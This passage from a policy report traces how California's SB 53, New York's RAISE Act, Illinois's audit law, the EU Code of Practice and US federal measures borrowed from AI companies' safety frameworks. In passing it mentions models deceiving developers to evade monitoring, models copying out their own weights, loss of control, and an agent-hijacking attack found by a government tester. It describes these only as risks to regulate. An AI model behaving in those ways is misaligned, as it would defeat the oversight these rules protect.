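Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence, but he agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted".

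A year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models and ignores the setting in which they are used. His published objections therefore don't explain very well why one bill failed and the other became law. The bills differ more clearly in how much they required of companies.

### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, for advice. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The report calls its approach "trust but verify". Developers know most about their own models, so rules should draw on that knowledge, but someone else has to be able to check what they claim.

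Bommasani and colleagues used examples from older industries to argue that publishing information is necessary but not enough, and that independent assessment has to go with it. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in private research while funding public doubt about it. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections speculative.

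California, New York and Illinois built on the companies' frameworks. Many developers had published thresholds that would trigger safety measures, and California's working group wanted policy to make sure that companies followed through.

The frameworks also served as evidence that the danger was growing. In February 2025 Anthropic had reported a "substantial probability" that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Without thresholds and tests, the companies would have had no such warnings to publish. Christiano had predicted in 2023 that company policies could justify regulation as well as inform it, and these warnings did help justify it, though they didn't show which rules would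 make the models safe.

In July 2025 Anthropic published a proposal for legislators, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, which would have required only the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. CSIS compared it with eight other laws, bills and agreements and judged it one of the two lightest. CSIS found that the proposal protected whistleblowers but included no security measures, although protecting model weights is a large part of Anthropic's own policy. SB 53 does require companies to address model weight security, so legislators did not simply copy the proposal.

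### SB 53, clause by clause

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* gives the same date. CSIS gives January 2027. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains several deadlines of 1 January 2027, but these apply to reports from state agencies and do not delay the developers' duties.

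**Who has duties.** A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure used in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

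Company frameworks have no counterpart to the revenue test, since each company wrote rules only for itself. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against thresholds based on a company's general characteristics, because a small company can build a risky model. Trade groups quoted that advice in opposing the bill, but legislators kept the test and raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

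It is hard to say which developers SB 53 covers. CSIS reported that in May 2026 public estimates put only three models above the computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. But when Anthropic wrote in support of SB 53, it described itself as one of the developers the bill would govern, so the public estimates probably miss some models.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, most of which have a recognisable counterpart in earlier company practice.

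| Subject in SB 53 | Closest counterpart in company practice |
|---|---|
| National and international standards, and industry best practice | Not among METR's five parts |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, in several tiers if the company wishes | Anthropic's safety levels; OpenAI's High and Critical |
| Safeguards that depend on the test results | The if-then commitment |
| Review of risks and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Anthropic's ASL-3 conditions for release, including to its staff |
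| Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | METR's principle that outsiders should be able to check |
| When and how the company updates the framework | Board approval of changes at Anthropic |
| Security of unreleased model weights against insiders and outsiders | ASL-3 security, which excluded sophisticated insiders |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | In part, Anthropic's automatic detection of misuse |
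| Internal governance that makes sure the company does all this | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight | In part, Anthropic's rules on staff use |

The law requires a company to describe how it approaches each subject but sets no minimum standard. The Assembly committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers need only explain whether and how they manage the risks. A company that gives outside evaluators a very small role can probably meet the clause on third parties by saying so.

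California's SB 53 sets a lower threshold for catastrophe than the companies did. Anthropic's 2023 policy concerned thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while SB 53 covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The legal threshold is at least 20 times lower for casualties and 100 times lower for damage.

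The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. This list is broader than Anthropic's current policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks and no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. That may be one reason Anthropic wrote a separate framework for regulators.

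SB 53 also doesn't count information as a risk if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that another chatbot gives them too. Anthropic's 2023 baseline of search engines and textbooks was similar. Meta's test of whether its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe was looser, because a rival's model could lower the risk that Meta counted.

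**Reports on each model.** Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering basic facts such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and how far outsiders took part. Developers can put all this in a system card, which companies were already publishing with new models. This is the statute's most direct adoption of company practice. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

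Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, though an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. Anthropic's 2023 policy already required quarterly reports inside the company, so the main change is that a government office now receives a summary.

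**Updates.** A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The clause does not prohibit changes that weaken the framework.

**Incidents.** A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds of critical incident:

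- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Late amendments narrowed some of these categories to events in which someone is actually harmed. The breach at Hugging Face killed or injured nobody and presumably caused far less than $1 billion in damage. No court has interpreted the text, but it appears that only the fourth category could apply, and only if the agents' conduct counted as deceiving OpenAI. A California developer may therefore not have to report such an event at all, although American nuclear plants must report their near misses.

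The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework. A developer with revenue below $500 million has reporting duties but faces no civil penalty under this clause. For a company just above that threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The September amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million.

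By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Earlier drafts let the attorney general adjust the scope by regulation. Bommasani and colleagues had wanted a way to update thresholds and to replace the measure they are based on, and the department can recommend either change. But its review covers only who has duties, and no agency has to advise on whether the ten subjects that frameworks must cover are the right ones.

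### How New York copied California

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* says the original required developers to adopt safety protocols before release, give them to the authorities, review them every year and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines could reach $10 million for a first offence and $30 million after that. CSIS adds that an early version barred developers from releasing high-risk models.

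Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a bill to amend it. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendment to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the entire first text and replaced it. California's findings begin by claiming that the state leads the world in AI "through companies large and small", and New York's begin with the same claim about New York. Both end with a sentence on developers taking due care, though New York's drafters changed California's "but" to "and".

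New York also adopted California's computing and revenue thresholds. It lowered the maximum penalty for a first violation to $1 million, the same as California's, but the maximum for later violations is $3 million, according to the governor's announcement of the agreed text. A company that only uses or builds on someone else's model has no duties as a frontier developer (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

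Other differences also survived, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* calls several of them important. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Its law also has a section on rulemaking authority, which California's legislators had removed from their bill. But New York dropped whistleblower protection, which CSIS considers cheap and effective.

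### Outside audits, in and out of the bills

Legislators found it hardest to agree on whether to require outside checks on companies. The California working group argued for independent assessment in June 2025. In July, legislators amended Wiener's bill to require companies to hire outside auditors from 2030. In September they removed that requirement, along with much else, to meet opponents' concerns. An early version of the RAISE Act had a similar requirement, which was also dropped after fierce opposition. Both laws now only require large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

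Illinois's statute, SB 315, is much like California's, with the same threshold of 50 casualties and the same deadlines for reporting incidents. But it also requires large developers to have independent audits from 2028. According to CSIS, the evaluators must write a report that identifies any failure to comply, and they can face penalties themselves. CSIS worries that this will discourage the small and often independent research groups that do such work.

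Karnofsky observes that lawmakers tend to require what companies already do, which fits California and New York well. Illinois is a partial exception because it required something no developer had fully practised and allowed time for auditors to appear. Such a delay seems sensible when companies can't yet meet a duty, but it is unclear why it succeeded in Illinois when California's longer delay did not.

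### Three tests of the debt

Similar documents can have a common ancestor, so a resemblance between the laws and the frameworks doesn't settle who copied whom.

New York copied whole sentences from California, but California borrowed mainly structure from the companies. The strongest signs of this borrowing are that California's law pairs capability thresholds with safeguards, refers to tiered thresholds, and accepts system cards. However, some of the same experts worked on several of these texts. CSIS notes that Bommasani helped write both the California report and the European code, and it attributes the resemblance to laws and company practices developing together. The similarities alone therefore don't rule out that the companies and legislators merely shared advisers.

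The California Legislature declared in the statute that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The Assembly committee listed SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the working group's report as influences on the bill, but not company frameworks. The working group had itself relied on those frameworks, so at least some of their influence was indirect. Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. Anthropic had an interest in presenting its own practices as the standard, but the comparison above mostly supports its claim.

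Several ideas in the state laws, such as safety plans and incident reports, were in use in Norway's offshore industry and the nuclear industry long before any AI framework, and California already had general whistleblower protections. The AI companies and METR added a way to apply a safety plan to a product whose abilities nobody can fully predict, by describing dangerous capabilities in advance and testing for them.

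Together, the tests suggest that the state laws borrowed heavily from company frameworks for their clauses on thresholds, safeguards and model reports, but only a little for those on incident reports, whistleblowers and who has duties.

The claim that company frameworks served as testbeds for regulation depends on finding a provision that legislators wrote differently because of how a test or safeguard had performed. The best candidate is the absence of a fixed testing interval or safety margin in California's SB 53, since Anthropic had lengthened its own testing interval and dropped its fixed margin in October 2024. But nothing in the statute or the committee's analysis connects the omission with Anthropic's changes, and a legislature that wanted light regulation would have left out both requirements anyway.

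### What the legislators left out

SB 53 defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe but leaves each company to decide which AI capabilities could cause one, at what level, and which safeguards are enough. The amended RAISE Act takes the same approach.

SB 53 also does not require companies to pause development or withhold a model. Companies promised to do so in the Seoul commitments, and SB 1047 and the early RAISE bill would have required something similar. Under SB 53, a company may release a model that it considers dangerous if its own framework allows this and its reports are accurate.

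Legislators could have copied a duty to pause, because Anthropic's policy still contained an implied one when SB 53 passed. In its letter of support, Anthropic warned that without the law, developers might face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Within two months of the law taking effect, Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause but had begun to disclose more. The practice that the law required therefore outlasted one that it left voluntary. This is only one company, and Anthropic had its own reasons for disclosing more, but the outcome is what one would expect if competition leads companies to drop their most burdensome promises first.

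In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS notes that no authority could have required this restriction, and that another developer might have decided differently.

### Judgments on the result

As CSIS found, modest state bills passed and the strictest failed, but this pattern rests on few cases. New York's final text is largely California's, so the two laws are closer to one success than two. The Illinois audits also don't fit the pattern well, because they go beyond what companies were doing.

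It is also hard to tell whether a bill passes because it matches what companies already do or because it costs them little. The fight over SB 53 suggests that matching existing practice helps somewhat. An earlier version passed the state senate 37 to 0, and a leading developer supported the bill. But the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected to a narrower version. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty.

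Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The fullest assessment of the law's first year is Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. They credit SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws and call it a critical first step. They argue that the law's purpose is to produce evidence for better rules later, so trusting companies to choose their own methods is a reasonable place to start. They add that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

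Several of these writers are judging a law based on their own advice, so their criticisms deserve more weight. Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 report, and Cuéllar, who co-led it, has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services. The writers' criticism about incidents matches the gap in the statute.

Describing SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims seems generous. The law does not provide for auditors, and it does not let agencies inspect a developer or demand the unredacted framework that the developer must keep for five years. SB 1047 would have done better here by letting the attorney general ask for unredacted records. Under SB 53, officials have to rely heavily on what companies send them and on whistleblowers. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which leaves out people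 a developer hires to attack its safeguards or audit its work.

The public will also see little of what the state receives. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Both reports will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers will learn roughly how many incidents there were, but not which company's framework failed to prevent them.

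## What the European Union's Code of Practice took from company frameworks

Under SB 53, California's officials depend mostly on what developers send them. European officials can demand documents, test models themselves and, in an extreme case, take a model off the market. But the EU's AI Act is vaguer than SB 53 about how developers should manage risks. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that arises from the most advanced abilities and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety, rights or society as a whole.

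Legislators left the details to a Code of Practice because the technology was so new, according to CSIS. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. They published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, and its Safety and Security chapter only to the most capable.

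Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties it covers are mandatory. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but not immunity. In the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

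### What the safety chapter requires

Each signatory with a model in the top class must have a "Safety and Security Framework". *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, treated this as another name for a responsible scaling policy or preparedness framework. Companies that already had such a document would have recognised most of the chapter, though its requirements nearly always went further.

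| Subject | What companies already did | What the Code added |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published one and revised it | An unredacted copy for the EU's AI Office; a yearly check on whether the company follows it |
| Risk tiers | Tied capability thresholds to safeguards | Four compulsory risks; a forecast of when the next tier will be reached |
| Decision to go ahead | Made the Seoul promise; Anthropic had a rule on pausing | A written justification for officials |
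| Evaluations | Tested for dangerous abilities | Elicitation at least as good as a likely attacker's |
| Outside evaluators | Used them by choice | A duty to use them, with two exemptions |
| Security | Mainly guarded against outside thieves | Protection against insiders, including AI models |
| Incident reports | Monitored for misuse | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
| Responsibility | Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer | Separate roles for managing risk, monitoring it and checking the work |

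Under the Code, companies define their own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The four compulsory risks are CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so in Europe Anthropic has to cover two risks for which its own policy has no threshold.

The Code also requires lighter tests at "trigger points" during a model's life and a safety margin to allow for tests that miss abilities and safeguards that fail. It doesn't set the size of the margin or the interval between tests. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its sixfold margin and three-month interval but kept the ideas behind them. The Code matches that change more closely than California's approach, which addresses neither subject, and this may be the best European candidate for a rule that company experience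 improved. But the chapter doesn't explain why it leaves out fixed numbers, and the drafters might have avoided them anyway to make the text last.

Signatories to the Code promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict, withhold or recall it as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. Neither California nor New York requires anything like this. Anthropic signed the Code, so it kept a version of this promise in Europe when it dropped the implied pause from its own policy in February 2026.

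The Code's weakness is that each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. However, the company must give the AI Office a detailed justification for them and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also supply at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see more than the summary scores.

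The Code requires companies to give qualified outside evaluators enough access, computing power and time to test a model. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. After release, companies must also let some independent evaluators study the model for free, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

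A company doesn't need outside testing before release if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't matter for safety, and must present no materially different danger. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference even if it never went through the Code's own assessment, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new flagship should rarely qualify for the exemption, because it will usually score higher than its predecessors.

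The other exemption covers companies that look for evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and can't find any. They must then count the missing tests as a source of uncertainty when they judge the risk. This seems a better answer to the shortage of auditors than dropping the requirement, as California did, although a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny might not search very hard.

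On security, the Code requires a company to plan for attackers outside government, defined as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access. The company must also plan for insiders, whom Anthropic had partly excluded from its ASL-3 standard two months earlier. The Code counts an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of storage as an insider. It doesn't name states among the attackers, only "other expected threat actors". The security duties don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

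The Code's deadline for a first incident report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A breach like the one at Hugging Face could therefore be reportable even though nobody was hurt. OpenAI notified the EU of that breach under the AI Act, according to a story linked in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Companies don't have to report every near miss, but a near miss can oblige them to reassess their framework and update their report to the AI Office.

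Under the Code, the public sees less than officials do. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, whereas California requires large developers to publish the framework itself, with redactions.

### A standard that companies help to set

The Code's definitions also draw on company practice. "Best practice" means whatever the providers of the most capable models accept at the time as the best way to assess and reduce risk. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Each company must write a framework that is at least state of the art and keep it that way.

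If one company finds a better safeguard, the standard for the others may rise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives some idea of how far, with scores from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere. If the AI Office took the state of the art to mean the best that any company does on each subject, most companies would have to improve. Karnofsky hoped in 2023 that voluntary practice would be a minimum standard of this kind.

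But companies could also agree on a weak standard. Four of the five frameworks compared earlier let a rival's conduct or products loosen the company's own rules, so a definition based on what providers accept might have favoured such clauses. The AI Office has resisted them. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, it said that companies may rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses count only the danger a model adds to what already exists. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports the Office's position, citing its account of the meeting.

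### What industry comment changed, and who signed

The experts published drafts and revised them after each round of comment. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, they said they had mostly simplified the structure, clarified the text and added essential details. They collected further comments through a survey, workshops with providers and working group meetings. LexisNexis reported that the code was due by 2 May and that the draft at the time already let providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The final text came ten weeks late and still let providers set those criteria.

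The best-documented concession to industry concerns outside evaluators. Companies' own frameworks had left outside evaluation optional, and companies argued that requiring it went beyond the AI Act, which allows a company to do the testing itself. Bengio replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". CSIS describes the clause that survived, with its exemptions, as somewhat reduced in scope, so the industry narrowed the requirement but did not remove it.

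The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Many of the others are small, and the safety chapter will matter to them only if they build a model in the top class. xAI signed only that chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign. Mistral AI had promised a framework at Seoul but not published one. Because it signed the Code, it must now write one for any model in the top class.

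### Who borrowed from whom

In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, compared several public company frameworks with the Code's safety and security measures. CSIS reports that the researchers found a great deal of alignment and took this as a sign of coherence between emerging regimes around the world. The comparison supports the view that companies had already accepted much of the Code in writing. Because it compared documents, it can't show how well companies carried out the measures, and a broad match could hide the differences in the table above.

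It also cannot show which way the ideas travelled. CSIS argues that the laws, the Code and the company frameworks developed together between late 2023 and 2025 because the same people worked on them. Bengio supported SB 1047 in California and began leading one of the Code's working groups soon after Newsom vetoed the bill. Some of the same civil society groups, in some cases with the same philanthropic funders, took part in both the United States and Europe. Only a few companies can afford to build frontier models, so officials everywhere heard from mostly the same firms.

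Two vice-chairs named on the Code's title page also wrote about AI safety policy. Markus Anderljung had co-written the 2024 paper that advised governments to begin with broad principles and move towards specific rules, which is close to what the EU did. Marta Ziosi co-wrote *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compared company frameworks with international risk management standards and credited the frameworks with introducing concrete mechanisms such as capability thresholds and triggers for evaluation. She later co-wrote the Carnegie assessment of SB 53.

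CSIS is probably right that no one simply copied anyone else, but Anthropic tied capability thresholds to safeguards in September 2023, almost two years before the Code required companies to do so. The Code also separates the people who take risks from those who check those risks, an older idea that the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) links to best practice in other safety-critical industries.

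The Code has since influenced company frameworks. Some companies have rewritten theirs to fit it, and METR (2025) has published a model framework that any company may copy, based first on the Code's third draft and then on the final text. METR wrote the model to meet a legal standard, two years after helping to invent these frameworks as voluntary promises.

### Whether the Code can learn

The European arrangement comes closer than a statute to the cycle Sabel and Zeitlin described. Legislators set broad goals, companies choose many of the means, and the AI Office receives their reports and can compare them. Article 56 of the Act also created a penalty default by letting the Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. This gave companies that disliked the drafts a reason to improve them rather than hope the process would fail.

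Companies can still define their tiers differently, but the AI Office can see the test results behind them, which outsiders usually can't.

Changing the Code doesn't require a vote in the European Parliament. Under the Act, the AI Office is to encourage the Code's review and adaptation, and experts can redraft it through much the same process they used to write it, although companies could decline to sign a stricter version. So far the Commission seems to have relied on interpreting the Code instead of revising it. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where it set out its position on marginal risk, and the Commission's October 2026 report offers companies a checklist for allocating responsibility. Interpretation is quick, but it can't easily add a duty that the text lacks.

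The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, but for models that were already on the market a year before that date, it must wait until August 2027. It sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests to developers about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

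By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. A regulator that asks both companies the same questions can begin to compare their answers. Under the voluntary frameworks, no one could require the companies to answer.

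The EU still has to verify companies' answers. In an open letter, also described by Uuk, three civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is working on its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

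## What United States federal guidance and bills took from company frameworks

Unlike the European Union and the three states, the United States federal government has relied mostly on voluntary agreement. Congress has passed no law requiring a safety framework, and federal action has consisted of voluntary promises, an executive order that lasted less than fifteen months, draft guidance and testing agreements. In 2026 members of Congress wrote bills that go well beyond the state laws, and OpenAI and Anthropic circulated proposals.

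### From promises to draft guidance

No company had published a framework when the White House announced its voluntary commitments in July 2023. Seven companies signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders adversarially test new models before release, to find out whether the models could help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or could copy themselves. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from both insiders and outsiders, share information about risks, and publish reports on each major new model.

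Some of what the companies promised was already company practice. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had let ARC Evals test whether the model could copy itself. But the commitments didn't set capability thresholds or say what a company would do if it found something dangerous. Anthropic's policy added both two months later, so at this stage ideas were moving in both directions between government and companies. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

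President Biden made part of the list compulsory in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the weights and the results of their tests. The order didn't require them to adopt safeguards or withhold a model. It defined the models of concern partly by dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build CBRN weapons, and it included models whose safeguards blocked those abilities. Anthropic had adopted a similar rule about refusals six weeks earlier. An order of that length takes months to prepare, so its drafters probably shared the idea with Anthropic and didn't borrow it.

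President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its proposed rule for quarterly reports. The order's most lasting contribution is the figure of 10²⁶ operations, which now appears in state laws and federal bills. That figure didn't come from a company's capability thresholds.

The order had also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, to produce guidance for developers. In July 2024, NIST's new AI Safety Institute published a draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). Each of the draft's seven objectives has a counterpart in the company frameworks of the time.

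| Objective in NIST AI 800-1 | Closest part of a company framework |
|---|---|
| Anticipate how people might misuse a model | The list of severe risks |
| Plan how to manage that risk | Capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them |
| Manage the risk of theft | Security for model weights |
| Measure the risk of misuse | Evaluations |
| Manage the risk before release | Conditions for release |
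| Collect and respond to information after release | Monitoring for misuse |
| Be open about the risk | Published frameworks and system cards |

NIST's draft follows the structure of the company frameworks more closely than any other federal document of the period. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published theirs by then, so NIST could have used them, although a careful engineer might have arrived at the same structure independently. The draft dealt only with people misusing a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI also had thresholds for what a model might do by itself. But it improved on many company frameworks by asking developers to begin by working out who might misuse a model and how, a step those frameworks still lack.

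The institute published a second draft of AI 800-1 on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, and took comments until March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. The final guidance would have been voluntary, but its absence matters because SB 53 requires developers to explain how they use national standards, and AI 800-1 would have been an obvious one to cite.

### Agreements in place of rules

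In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their new models for testing before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the testing continued.

These agreements can give the government information that it doesn't get from reading frameworks. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could take control of the computer it was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. But CAISI has no power to regulate, and the public learned of the flaws from OpenAI.

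In early June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which elsewhere calls them cyber reviews. IAPP's *A view from DC* interpreted the order as a turn towards oversight of the most powerful models, at least on national security. The order extended something the leading developers were already doing.

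The choice to offer access may have been less free than it sounds. In the same month, the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A company that has seen this happen has reasons to offer access besides wanting its models tested.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but no court can enforce these commitments (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

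METR's 2023 list also included accountability, but the accord's three elements look more like the rules American law has imposed on listed companies' accounts since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Financial auditors can check accounts against shared accounting standards, whereas an AI safety auditor would mostly have the company's own framework to check against, and the accord's three elements set no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

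### The bill that became the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 4 June. The draft borrowed heavily from the states. It would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks, and it took its definition of catastrophe and its incident-reporting deadlines of 15 days or 24 hours from California.

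The draft added independent verification organisations, which neither companies nor states had, and CAISI would have licensed them. According to the Roll Call report on ArcaMax, they would have checked twice a year whether a developer complied with the law and whether its framework was adequate. IAPP traced the idea to Illinois, whose legislature had just passed its audit requirement. In exchange, the draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

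Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July. It divides developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations into three tiers, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer must also publish and follow a framework, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does. This tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
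- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

The bill's required contents for a framework closely follow California's list, and so derive from company practice. They cover thresholds, tests, release decisions, weight security and internal governance. The bill does not separately list two of California's subjects, which are safeguards that depend on test results and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The first omission may be a drafting slip, because one clause refers to "such mitigation" as if an earlier clause had introduced it. The bill's definition of a framework does include mitigating risk, and the licensed verifiers must consider internal use.

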